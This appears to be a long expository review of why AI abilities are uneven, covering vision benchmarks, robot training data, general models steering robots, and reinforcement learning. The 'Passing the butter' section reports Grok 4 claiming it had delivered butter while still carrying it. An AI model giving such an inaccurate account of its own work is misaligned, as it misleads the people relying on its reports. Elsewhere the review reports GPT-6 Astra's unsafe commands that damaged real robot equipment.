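Guo and colleagues gave the same questions to 25 models, so their results also show how quickly models are improving. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5%, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%. Zhang and colleagues still counted Opus 4.8 as a frontier model in July, so the score nearly doubled within a few months. It rose by at least 16 points in each of the test's four areas (time, space, social understanding and abstract patterns).

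Progress was less even at OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0% and its successor GPT-6 Sol 31.2%, a difference well within the margin of error, but GPT-6.1 Sol then reached 46.6%. The questions were new, so developers are unlikely to have trained these models to answer them, and the gains probably reflect better vision in general. One cannot tell from the scores whether that improvement came from more data, a different design or more post-training.

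Scores on BabyVision have risen too. LLM Stats' *BabyVision*, a leaderboard last updated in June 2026, lists 68.5% for Kimi K2.6, up from Gemini 3 Pro's 49.7% in January. Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, reported the 68.5% itself and employs some of BabyVision's authors. The leaderboard doesn't specify whether the model used tools. On HumanSightBench, Kimi K2.6 solved only 42.2% of questions with three tries, so a high score on one of these tests doesn't guarantee a high score on another.

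Some of the largest gains come from tools. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5% on ActiveVision unaided and 50.6% when it could write and run code to analyse the pictures. It took almost 14 minutes per question, while people took about half a minute. The tools were most useful for comparing shapes, which a program can cut out and measure. On the tracing tasks, GPT-5.5 with tools got only one of 25 questions right, and Fable 5 got ten.

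Guo and colleagues tested four models on Humanity's Sixth Sense with a harness, software that gives a model tools and lets it work in several steps. Claude Opus 5 improved from 30.8% to 51.3% on a subset of 388 questions. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 59.3%. A current AI product may therefore answer questions about a photograph better than the scores without tools suggest, if it gives the model such tools and enough time.

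### How the choice of questions affects the scores

None of these tests is a random sample of the pictures people show to AI models. Su and colleagues checked that people could answer each question, then removed the questions that models had already mastered. Suppose a model answers 95 out of 100 everyday questions correctly. If researchers discard 90 that it always gets right, it answers only five of the remaining ten correctly, and its score drops from 95% to 50% although its vision hasn't changed.

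Su and colleagues say their scores don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. They don't report which models they used to screen the questions, what counted as mastery or how many questions they removed. If one of the eight models in the final comparison was also used for screening, that may have lowered its score more than the others'.

The way questions are selected also raises the human results. Three adults normally had to answer a question correctly within a minute before it could enter HumanSightBench. Guo and colleagues required their reviewers to agree unanimously on every answer. These rules sensibly remove ambiguous questions, but they also remove questions that people find difficult. Narayanan's complaint that researchers pick the tasks on which people and machines differ applies here too, so the size of the gap may not be typical.

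Some unsuitable questions may have passed the screening. The ring question fits poorly with the one-minute limit, since a person would have to find and count nearly two matching rings a second. Another question, in Humanity's Sixth Sense, asks what caused a pile of debris in a photograph. GPT-6 Astra answered that it was an earthquake, but the correct answer was that the photograph doesn't show the cause. That question tests whether a model expresses uncertainty as much as how well it sees.

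Scores also depend on how repeated attempts are counted. HumanSightBench counts a question as solved if any of three attempts is right, so GPT-6 Astra's average accuracy per attempt could be anywhere from 21.9% (if it got each solved question right only once) to its reported 65.6% (if it got each one right every time). Artificial Analysis requires all three attempts to be right, so its 64% for Gemini 4 Carbon indicates much more dependable performance than GPT-6 Astra's 65.6%.

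### What could cause the failures

A test score does not show why a model failed. When a model counts 56 rings instead of 106, its training data may have contained too few pictures with accurate counts. But the encoder may also have merged neighbouring rings, the language part may have lost track of which rings it had counted, or the model may have misunderstood which rings to include. Su and colleagues make this point about their own results and add that only a training experiment could show whether more data would close a gap.

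Gaps in training data are a natural explanation when a model fails to recognise something. The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent on basic visual entity* describes WorldVQA, a set of 3,500 questions in which the model has to name exactly what a picture shows. For a picture of a Bichon Frise, "dog" counts as wrong. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 47.4%. Models did relatively well on brands and sports, which are common online, and worse on nature and culture, where they often gave a general term such as "flower". We would expect this pattern from the counts of image captions, though telling two flowers apart may also be harder than telling two logos apart.

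The tangled ropes differ because people can follow a line through a tangle they have never seen before. Training data would need to cover the skill of tracing, and captions seldom describe the path a line takes. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an open model with 8 billion parameters on 1,400 puzzles like those in BabyVision. Its score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score on tracing and similar tasks fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. This was a small amount of data late in training, so the result is weak evidence of what millions of such puzzles in pretraining would do.

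#### Shapes squeezed into words

Chen and colleagues favour an explanation they call the "verbalization bottleneck", in which models translate pictures into a language-like form before reasoning about them and lose whatever words can't express. The task in one puzzle is to choose the piece that fits a gap in a pattern of hexagons, which a person would do by comparing the shapes. Gemini 3 Pro described one option's "shoulder" and another's "narrow neck", words that could fit several different outlines, and picked the wrong piece.

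The explanation fits the training result, since longer written reasoning should help least with a winding line that is hard to put into words. But the drop on those tasks is only about one question out of 83, so the evidence is slight. The encoder also turns a picture into lists of numbers rather than words, and as Zhang and colleagues note, the model may be able to attend to different parts of the picture as it reasons. Researchers still have to show at which stage information is lost, if any is lost.

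A second experiment by Chen and colleagues counts somewhat against the idea. They gave 280 of the puzzles to image generators, which could draw the answer on the picture instead of describing it. If the need for words were the main obstacle, drawing should have helped most with tracing. The best generator, Google's Nano Banana Pro, solved 18.3% of the puzzles overall but none of the mazes or tangled lines. Removing the need for a verbal answer was clearly not enough to solve these tracing puzzles, but this is only weak evidence because image generators differ from chat models in many other ways.

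#### When the expected word wins

A language prior is an expectation learned from text that can override what a picture shows. In one HumanSightBench example, a jagged speech bubble contains the letters "cirto". All four models whose answers Su and colleagues printed read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three attempts. Unlike the ring counts, these errors were consistent. The models had probably recognized enough of the letters to find a similar word, and "shout" suited the jagged bubble.

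GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake with ciphers when it replaced an unlikely message with a more likely one. In this sense, language priors are also an effect of the training distribution. But the cause would be an abundance of ordinary text rather than a shortage, and adding more could strengthen the priors. Examples in which the picture contradicts the expected word would be a better remedy.

The runs without pictures don't show how common such errors are. A score of 6.6% on Humanity's Sixth Sense shows that expectations alone rarely lead to right answers, but they could still cause many wrong ones when the picture is present. To measure that, researchers would need pairs of pictures that are identical except that one agrees with the expectation and the other violates it. Su and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate types of failure and don't estimate how common each type is.

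#### The encoder or the language part

If a model misreads a picture, the vision encoder may have lost the detail, or the language part may have failed to use it. Researchers can investigate this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the encoder's output alone. For example, they could train one to distinguish pictures of seven dots from pictures of eight. If the probe succeeds where the full model fails, the encoder kept the information and the fault lies in a later part of the model. If the probe fails, the encoder has probably lost the information, although it may have stored it in a form too complicated for a simple classifier.

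Outsiders can probe open models but not GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, because a probe requires access to the model's internals. The benchmark scores above depend only on final answers, so the evidence about the strongest models is indirect. Han and colleagues' finding that perception varied with the encoder comes from much smaller models.

Changing how a picture reaches the model can greatly improve accuracy. *ResVision* (2026) presents a method that changes how software resizes a picture and how the model inspects its parts. With this method, the average accuracy of four models on BabyVision's questions about fine detail rose from 42.3% to 78.1%, but on questions about tracing it rose only from 40.0% to 50.7%. The figures imply an increase from about 44% to 72% over the whole test.

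A gain that comes from handling the same test pictures differently can't be due to new training pictures. Much of the models' weakness on fine detail apparently arose because the detail never reached them in a usable form. Their weakness in tracing seems to have a further cause. Training data could still matter for both weaknesses, since a model with more practice might cope better with ordinary resizing.

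Videos show a similar effect. Models that can't take in a whole video receive a selection of still frames, so they can't report an event that happened between two frames. GPT-6 Astra scored 17.9 points higher on the videos in Humanity's Sixth Sense with up to 500 frames than with ten. Models and people also don't always compete on equal terms. The reviewers for HumanSightBench could zoom in on the original picture, while some models received a resized copy.

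Looking again doesn't correct every kind of error, however. In the harness experiment by Guo and colleagues, tools reduced most kinds of perceptual error by about a fifth. But models mistook overlap in the flat picture for alignment in space in 101 answers with the tools, hardly fewer than the 102 without them. Enlarging part of a photograph gives more detail but adds no direct measurement of distance. People judge depth well from the same flat photographs, perhaps because they have spent years reaching for things and walking around them. A test of still images and videos can't show whether a model could learn this from more pictures or would need experience of acting in the world.

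## What robots show about missing physical data

A robot has to act on what it sees. To stack two bowls, it must find them, close its gripper in the right place, hold on firmly enough and notice if one slips. Researchers call this kind of skill embodied competence. The coverage explanation predicts that models trained on web data will be especially weak at it, because the web contains very few records of it.

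### What robot data is and why the web has little

In robotics, a "policy" is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements. To train one by imitation, developers need synchronized recordings of the camera images, the angle of every joint, the command sent to each motor, and sometimes the forces on the gripper. The commands matter most because the policy must learn to produce them.

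One way to record training data for robots is teleoperation, which Goldberg (2025) compares to puppetry in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*. A person repeatedly steers a robot by remote control through a task such as folding a towel. Each run yields a few minutes of video and the position history of every motor. Factories use thousands of robots, but Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, notes that companies save little of the data these robots produce. Most of it would be repetitive, since a welding robot makes nearly the same movements all day.

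He also considers two substitutes. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking or folding laundry, but software cannot yet recover exact finger movements from a flat picture. Simulators can produce any amount of video together with the motor commands. This works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but badly for handling objects, which depends on friction and on tiny changes of shape that are very hard to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

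Robots are therefore good at the skills for which simulators supply plenty of accurate data, as the coverage explanation predicts. But the physics that makes contact hard to simulate may also make it hard to learn, so this comparison doesn't show whether robots struggle with contact because data is scarce or because the skill itself is difficult.

### How large the gap is

Goldberg estimates that a person would need around 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest robot dataset reported when he wrote held about one year of recordings.

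The figure for text is easy to check. Take a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, and assume three quarters of a word per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute:

15 trillion × 0.75 ÷ 250 ÷ 60 = 750 million hours

That is about 86,000 years of reading without a break, so Goldberg's estimate is reasonable.

Goldberg's figure for robots is out of date. It fits the dataset behind π0, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, which *Developing Vision-Language-Action Model from Egocentric Videos* (2025) puts at over 10,000 hours. A few months after Goldberg's article, the robotics company Generalist AI announced a much larger collection. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports 270,000 hours of data from homes, warehouses and workplaces, and the company says its next model, GEN-1, used half a million. The largest collection of first-person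 video is Egocentric-1M, which the company Build AI released in April 2026. Labellerr's *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, puts it at roughly a million hours.

| Collection | Hours | Years without a break | Hours of text for each hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens of text, read aloud or silently at 250 words a minute | 750 million | 86,000 | 1 |
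| π0 | 10,000 | 1.1 | 75,000 |
| GEN-0 | 270,000 | 31 | 2,800 |
| GEN-1 | 500,000 | 57 | 1,500 |
| Egocentric-1M | 1 million | 114 | 750 |

Developers have greatly narrowed the gap, partly by collecting a different kind of data. According to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, Generalist AI relied on "data hands", wearable pincers that record people's small movements as they work. Egocentric-1M is video of people using their own hands. Neither kind of recording contains the commands for a robot's motors, so software has to translate the human movements into robot movements.

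The variety of training data matters as well as the quantity. Goldberg reports that Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years from robots that sorted over 100 million packages. That is about 190,000 hours from real robots, far more than his figure for the largest training dataset, but nearly all of it comes from one job. A robot trained on this data could become excellent at sorting packages but learn little about folding towels.

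### Why hours, tokens and bytes disagree

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence, makes a comparison that points the other way. He sets the text a model trains on against what a young child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for roughly 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, the total is

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million ≈ 115 trillion bytes

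At four bytes per token, the text corpus holds 60 trillion bytes. By this measure, the child has taken in about twice as much data as the model. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. At 20 megabytes a second, the child would have taken in almost 20 times as much.

The two comparisons seem to contradict each other because Goldberg counts hours and LeCun counts bytes. *Xperience-10M*, a dataset of first-person recordings, shows how much the unit matters. It has 10,000 hours of activity from six video streams, with sound, depth and body movement, and takes up about a petabyte (a thousand trillion bytes). It includes 2.88 billion colour images. Suppose that a vision encoder turns each into 256 tokens:

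| Unit | 15-trillion-token text corpus | *Xperience-10M* | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 750 million | 10,000 | Text, by 75,000 times |
| Tokens | 15 trillion | 0.74 trillion | Text, by 20 times |
| Bytes | 60 trillion | 1,000 trillion | Recordings, by 17 times |

Bytes measure the raw signal, much of which repeats. A kitchen wall looks the same from one second to the next, and six cameras record it six times. A byte of text usually carries more new information because writers leave out most of what does not change. Counting hours gives an hour of idling the same weight as an hour of skilled work, and token counts depend on the encoder's design. Finding out how much a policy can learn from the data takes an experiment, because none of these units measures it.

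### How web knowledge becomes movement

Most researchers working on general-purpose robots try to make up for the shortage with data from the web. They take an ordinary multimodal model and train it further on robot recordings to produce a vision-language-action model. This model takes in camera images, a written instruction and usually the robot's joint positions, and outputs the next few movements. Some designs give each small movement its own token, so the model predicts movements just as it predicts words. Others, including π0, attach a second network that produces smooth motion as continuous numbers. The robot carries out the movements, takes new pictures and repeats the process.

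In principle, web data and robot recordings complement each other. Suppose the robot recordings show people picking up cups and spoons but never a stapler. The web data includes many staplers, so the model can find one when asked, and the movement for grasping it resembles movements it has practised. Web data can also help it plan, for example by opening a drawer before reaching inside. But captions and articles rarely record how hard to press or exactly when to let go, so the model has to learn those from the robot recordings.

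Physical Intelligence tested how much the robot recordings contribute. It trained its π0.6 model, which had already learned from a large amount of robot data, on a set of household tasks. The policies succeeded 52% of the time and completed 72% of the steps on average. For comparison, the company trained a standard vision-language model without the earlier robot data. That model never completed a task and averaged 9% progress. This is the company's own test, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. It shows that web knowledge and some practice at the task were not enough for a policy of this type.

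A robot can complete a task in a demonstration without being able to do it reliably. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes 15 household challenges devised by the roboticist Benjie Holson, such as opening a door with a key. Holson expected them to take years, but Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months, including washing windows and spreading peanut butter. Its robots succeeded in only about half of their attempts.

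### What more recordings add

Developers of language models can predict fairly well how the average error will fall as they add data, and Generalist AI claims a similar relationship for robots. In its tests, the amount of pretraining data predicted how closely a model's next movement would match the recorded one after further training on a task. The company argued from this that data no longer limits robotics. But when it later announced GEN-1, it conceded that the model does not solve all tasks.

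A robot can get better at predicting its next movement and still fail at most long tasks, because each step is another chance to fail. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps, each succeeds 95% of the time, and the robot can't recover from a mistake. It will finish about 36% of its attempts. Halving the failure rate to 2.5% per step raises that to about 60%. Long tasks therefore need much more reliable movements than short ones, and a robot can remain unreliable for a long time even as its predictions steadily improve.

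Recordings of people can be better training data for robots than recordings of robots. *HumanEgo* (2026) compared the two on one task, serving bread, using the same policy design for both. Thirty minutes of first-person video of people produced a success rate of 95%, while thirty minutes of teleoperation produced 65%. Eight minutes of human video produced 57.5%. People with their hands free moved more smoothly, paused less and took more varied paths than people steering a robot, so each minute contained more useful movement. Counting hours of data can therefore mislead. The comparison covers only one task, but it is unusually clean because only the data source changed.

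*EgoScale* (2026) reports that the benefit continues at a much larger scale. Its robots, which have hands with many joints, improved consistently as the researchers trained them on more first-person video. The video came with hand tracking, which turns pictures of a moving hand into something close to a record of commands. Video with such tracking is scarce. *EgoDex*, a dataset recorded with Apple's Vision Pro headset to track every finger, has 829 hours.

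Robots may also learn new tasks faster after training on large amounts of varied recordings. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model from August 2026 that can copy a short, simple task after one example. According to gmagazine, it succeeded 59% of the time across ten tasks, and 83% after brief training on five minutes of data per task. Generalist AI chose the tasks and reported the figures itself.

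Scores are lower on public tests. RoboDojo is a set of 42 simulated tasks with a leaderboard of 40 trained policies. As of 10 September 2026, the top policy, DM0.5, had an average success rate of 19.3%. Among the leading policies, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the best score on the tasks that test generalisation, which include randomised versions, at 17%.

### A general model at the controls

The leaderboard figures come from *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which also tested a general language model, GPT-6 Astra, for comparison. Astra received three camera views of each scene and specified the position and angle each gripper should move to next. Conventional software worked out the joint movements. Without further training on robot data for the test, Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 trials, more than any of the 40 policies.

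| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GalaxeaVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 12.8% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 7.3% |
| Long sequences of steps | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 14.9% |

Astra did best on tasks that depend mostly on understanding what to do. It arranged number blocks to solve equations in 40% of attempts, while no trained policy succeeded in more than a few. But it built a tower in only 2% of attempts, compared with 78.7% for the best policy, and in one case knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next. In a mahjong task, Astra could identify the tile that matched its opponent's but never completed the task, while the best policy succeeded 90% of the time.

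These results fit the coverage explanation well, since web data covers equations and the rules of mahjong, while robot data covers the movements. However, the comparison was not entirely even, because Zhang and colleagues gave Astra a description of each task and how it was scored, which the trained policies never received. Outsiders also don't know whether OpenAI included robot recordings in Astra's training data. Two other language models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash, scored 0.9% and 1.9% with the same software, so web pretraining does not guarantee even Astra's modest level of skill.

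Astra succeeded, while the standard model failed every household task at Physical Intelligence, but their jobs were different. Astra only had to choose where the gripper should go and could pause to reason after each movement, whereas a trained policy has to produce the movement itself.

#### From simulation to real arms

Zhang and colleagues also tried Astra on real robots, but stopped after it repeatedly gave unsafe commands and damaged equipment. Leet, Menon and colleagues completed a larger test in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026), using software to limit how far an arm could move at once. Nine general models controlled a pair of real arms on six RoboDojo tasks, such as stacking bowls and capping a pen, with 20 trials per task and up to 40 actions per trial.

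The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, averaged 48.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 was 0.13 points behind. The scores include credit for partial progress. For example, putting one of three objects in a safe earns 25%, and the full score requires closing the lid. Most trials ended before the task was complete, although the five strongest models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of their attempts. GPT-6 Astra graded the videos, including those of its own trials, which is a reason for some caution.

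Leet and colleagues calculate that the record score doubled every 53.9 days between July and October 2026. This doubling can't continue, because a score of 48.4% can double only once before reaching the maximum. But the improvement is substantial, and much of it came from better grasping. GPT-5.6 Sol closed its gripper on nothing in 64% of attempts, while the stronger models missed about a third of the time.

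The improvement need not have come from robot data. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a test with a robot dog in which Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its own models. According to Benzinga, the gains came from scaling up the models in general, not from robotics training. Claude Opus 4.7 could steer the dog to a beach ball but not control the dog's motion accurately enough to move the ball as intended.

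If general training improves physical skill this quickly, the amount of robot data cannot be the only limit. Transfer could explain part of the gain, since a model that judges distances better in photographs should also place a gripper more accurately. So far, though, the weakness in precision largely remains.

### Passing the butter

Another kind of test leaves out the fine movements. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in charge of a small wheeled robot without arms, built on the base of a robot vacuum cleaner. The models could drive, turn, take photographs, consult a map and send messages, while the robot's software handled obstacles. The full job was to fetch butter for someone in another room, and the researchers also tested five parts of it separately. Three people did the same tasks through a web page with the same tools, without knowing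 the building or the tasks in advance.

| Task | Best model score | All six models, average | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages by the door | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which bag holds the butter | 80% | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient takes the butter | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Plan a route in short stages | 60% | 20% | 100% |
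| Do the whole job | 40% | 27% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score, 40%, compared with 95% for people. Each model had only five attempts per task, so a single success counts as 20%. Sharrock and colleagues say Claude Opus 4.1's 60% on route planning was probably luck, because the models kept choosing targets in a straight line through walls and sometimes drifted around the corner. The models tested are from 2025, and general models have since become much better at controlling robots.

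Missing data on contact and force can't explain these failures, because the tasks involve neither. In one run, Grok 4 said it had delivered the butter, then set off for its charger six seconds later with the butter still on its tray. A person wouldn't need to be told to wait, and people seldom write such things down, so reporting bias could be part of the cause. A model could also have the knowledge and fail to use it. Claude Opus 4.1 waited properly in one of its five attempts.

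Google DeepMind's Gemini ER 1.5, a version of Gemini with extra training in physical reasoning for robots, scored 27%, lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It may have been based on a smaller Gemini model, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra training hurt performance.

### Hardware, touch, speed and practice

A robot may also fail because of its body, which more training data cannot change. *EgoScale* lists the limited abilities of robot hands among the obstacles to skilled handling. In the test by Leet and colleagues, only six of 180 trials ended with even one bottle standing upright. The bottles were so far away that the arms had to stretch almost fully, and the software limited how far the grippers could tilt.

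Human operators can help test this explanation, because if a person can do a task by remote control, the robot's body is good enough for it. The people in *Butter-Bench* used the same robot as the models and nearly always succeeded, which rules out the hardware as the main cause there. Teleoperation datasets provide similar evidence for robot arms, since a recording of an arm folding a towel shows that it can fold one. The robot may still be awkward to operate, as the comparison in *HumanEgo* suggests. Leet and colleagues report no human results for their six tasks, so the share of failures caused by the arms is unknown.

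A lack of touch is a more plausible obstacle. The bowls in that test were too wide to grasp whole, so the gripper had to pinch the thin rim. Its reading was the same after a successful pinch as after closing on nothing, whereas a person would feel the difference at once. The stronger models checked by lifting the gripper and looking, while the weaker ones often let go of bowls they were already holding. Better sensing would have made the visual check unnecessary, but the lack of touch did not make the task impossible.

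Adding a sensor isn't enough by itself. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave models force-sensor readings from a simulated arm's gripper after every movement. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, still completed only 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. The web contains few such readings, so models have had little chance to learn what they mean. Missing sensors and missing data are partly the same problem, because touch can't be recorded without a sensor.

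Slow reactions matter most when something is moving or could fall over. Berman and colleagues calculate that a model would need to issue about 83 commands a second to keep a legged robot balanced, but current models manage one every few seconds. The researchers therefore paused the simulation while each model worked out its next command. The 5.5% came from a paused simulation, so slowness did not cause those failures. Even with the pauses, no model could get a simulated humanoid to stand up.

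Real arms cannot be paused in this way. Gemini 4 Argon needed more than eight minutes for each completed stage of a task, and an arm sometimes overheated while holding its position. Developers often split the work to deal with this problem. In Helix, a system from the company Figure, a slow vision-language model interprets the scene and a fast policy sends commands 200 times a second. In the tests by Berman and colleagues, models did far better on the kitchen tasks when they supervised a trained policy than when they worked alone. But on tasks the policy could already do, it usually did better without a model supervising it.

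#### Learning by doing

The bread-serving robot learned one physical task from half an hour of people's movements, although Mitchell stresses that people learn by acting. But recordings mostly show successful actions. They include few examples of someone correcting a slightly loose grip, and a robot has to make that kind of correction as soon as it makes a small mistake. Physical Intelligence points to reinforcement learning on a robot's own attempts as a way to make its policies more reliable.

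Models can already make some use of the results of their actions. Berman and colleagues devised a new pinball game so that it could not have been in any model's training data. On this game and on balancing a pendulum, older and newer models did about equally well at the first attempt, except for Mythos Preview on the pendulum. The newer ones improved much more on later attempts. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, however, showing Astra a recording of someone else's success lowered its success rate from 22.9% to 17.9% when the example included pictures and to 12.9% when it was in words. Astra may have copied positions that were wrong for the new scene. In several other trials, it detected that its arm had landed in the wrong place and corrected the next movement.

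The models in these tests used feedback within a session, but their parameters stayed the same, so the tests don't show what a model would learn if most of its training consisted of its own actions. The four-year-old in LeCun's calculation has had such training, and has needed far fewer hours than a robot. GEN-1 was trained on half a million hours of data, over 30 times as long as the child has been awake. The child chose what to touch and felt the result, but also started with a brain that, on Erdil's account, evolution had prepared for the job. To separate the effect of the child's own actions from that of its evolved brain, researchers could train one policy on its own attempts and an identical one on recordings of another robot's attempts, with the same tasks and number of hours for both.

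## What deployed systems show about later training and tools

The models people use have been through post-training, and many run in a harness that gives them tools and memory. Developers can improve the post-training and the harness without changing the pretraining data, and some researchers think both now affect where models are strong more than that data does.

The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment that predates most of this work. Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and advice on writing prompts. In one part of the experiment, the consultants worked on 18 tasks that the researchers judged to be within GPT-4's abilities, such as proposing a new shoe and planning its marketing. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of these tasks, worked 25.1% faster and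 produced work that graders rated over 40% higher.

The other part had a single task, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong. Consultants used a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a company. About 84% of those without AI gave the right advice, and those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to. This shows that skilled workers can fail to notice when a task is beyond a model's ability. It doesn't show how common such tasks were or why GPT-4 failed. The tasks that models fail at have also changed a lot since.

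### Practice on problems a computer can check

Karpathy attributes much of the change to reinforcement learning. Willison (2025) quotes his argument that a model can become very good at any task it can "practice", meaning that the developer can restart the task, run many attempts and score each one automatically. Programming meets all three conditions. In an example from Dwarkesh Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a thousand copies of a model each try to add the same missing feature to their own copy of a software project.

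In his review of 2025, excerpted in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), Karpathy writes that this reinforcement learning was such good value that it took up computing power meant for pretraining. Models stayed about the same size while reinforcement learning runs became much longer. He credits these runs with most of the year's progress. In a passage quoted on the blog hsu.cy (2025), he also writes that models "spike" in ability near subjects with checkable answers. Karpathy wrote this as a well-informed outsider, before he joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May 2026 (Buntz, *Why Anthropic hired OpenAI co-founder and Software 3.0 proponent Karpathy*, 2026).

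Developers also have to choose to train on a task. Karpathy said in a talk, quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, that users are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing". His example was GPT-4's chess, which involved a choice about pretraining data.

The mathematics of practice resembles that of pretraining. Suppose each success earns a reward of 1 and each failure earns nothing. If *q*ᵢ is the share of practice tasks of type *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the model's success rate on them, reinforcement learning tries to raise

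*J* = *q*₁*p*₁ + *q*₂*p*₂ + … + *q*ₘ*p*ₘ

Karpathy's account also explains uneven capability by coverage, but of practice tasks instead of text. It has the same form as the equation for the average error. If developers leave out a type of task, its share is zero, and the model can improve at it only through transfer.

Developers can create practice tasks for skills that no existing text covers, but a model learns little from a task it never solves. Many training methods have the model try each problem several times and reinforce the attempts that did better than the others. With 16 attempts per problem, a model that succeeds one time in ten will solve 81% of problems at least once. A model that succeeds one time in a thousand will solve only 1.6%, and on the rest it has no successful attempts to reinforce. The initial success rate comes largely from pretraining, so the benefit of practice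 depends on what the model has already learned from text.

### Where the text and practice accounts differ

Models get plenty of both training text and practice in programming and mathematics, so both accounts predict that models will do well there. Subjects with plenty of only one are a better test of the two accounts.

The web is full of jokes, for example, but no program can reliably score them. According to programmerraja's *AI insights*, a set of notes on Karpathy's remarks, Karpathy complains that the best models still tell the joke that scientists don't trust atoms because they "make everything up". He attributes this to a lack of reinforcement learning for humour. The anecdote is second-hand, and the text account can explain it too, because next-token prediction favours a joke that is very common online. A better test would have people rate many jokes from successive models.

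Pretraining includes much less good material on operating a computer through its screen than on writing code, although software can check results such as whether an order went through. Dwarkesh Patel finds that models have improved more slowly at computer use than at coding or mathematics. He attributes this partly to the shortage of multimodal data and partly to the difficulty of practising. Amazon would soon block a thousand agents that tried the same checkout, so developers have to build imitation websites, which takes a lot of labour.

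Patel treats this as a separate requirement from having a checkable answer, though Karpathy's conditions include restarting a task and making many attempts. Computer use is short of both pretraining data and practice that is easy to run, so its slow progress doesn't favour either explanation. A developer could distinguish between them by giving the same pretrained model far more imitation websites to practise on.

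The accounts also imply different things about tasks the models did not practice. Patel says developers are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks will produce a general ability to solve problems. Karpathy expects less, saying of less measurable subjects in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* that "anything that feels softer is, like, worse."

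The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* quotes him contrasting ChatGPT's free voice mode, which answers simple questions badly, with OpenAI's best coding product, which can reorganise a large program in an hour. The voice mode uses an older model, so the comparison is partly between old and new models, which makes it weaker evidence of uneven ability within a single model.

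In an announcement quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 controls robots much better than earlier Claude models, even on tasks for which it had no explicit training. On RoboDojo, it did better than other general models with the same harness and better than most systems built for robots. These results point towards broader transfer, but only Anthropic knows what the training contained, and a model with "no explicit training" on a task could still have trained on closely related ones.

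Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, favours a different explanation. The Yale Review quotes him as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that the problem is fundamental. If he is right, developers can fill known gaps with more text or practice, but models will stay weak in areas where they have neither.

### A car wash 50 metres away

The best-known example of such a gap resembles the question about the repair shop in Sri Lanka. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces it to a post on the social network Mastodon. A user who wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral whether to walk or drive, and all four recommended walking. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Says Walk* that the company Opper AI tested 53 models in February 2026 and that only five answered correctly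 across repeated trials.

*BrainBench* (2026), in which models averaged 40% on questions with similar physical constraints, attributes the failure to common patterns in text. Models have learned from many examples that walking makes sense for short distances, and they don't apply their knowledge that a car has to be at the car wash. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this "salience bias" because the stated distance distracts from the unstated requirement. One answer it quotes suggests driving only if the user has trouble walking.

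Karpathy uses the same question to illustrate a lack of practice. In the talk that Dubach quotes, he calls it "insane" that Claude Opus 4.7 can reorganise a 100,000-line program and still answer that he should walk. A developer could easily train a model on this question because it has a definite answer, but the same is true of many other everyday questions.

#### How much the distance counts

Li and colleagues tested how the distance affects the answer in seven open models, whose probabilities researchers can read directly. They varied it from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and calculated

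*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

A positive score means the model favours walking. At *s* = 2.2, it gives walking about nine times the probability of driving. If the model based its answer on the need for the car, the score would stay below zero and hardly change with distance. For comparison, the researchers asked about going to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close.

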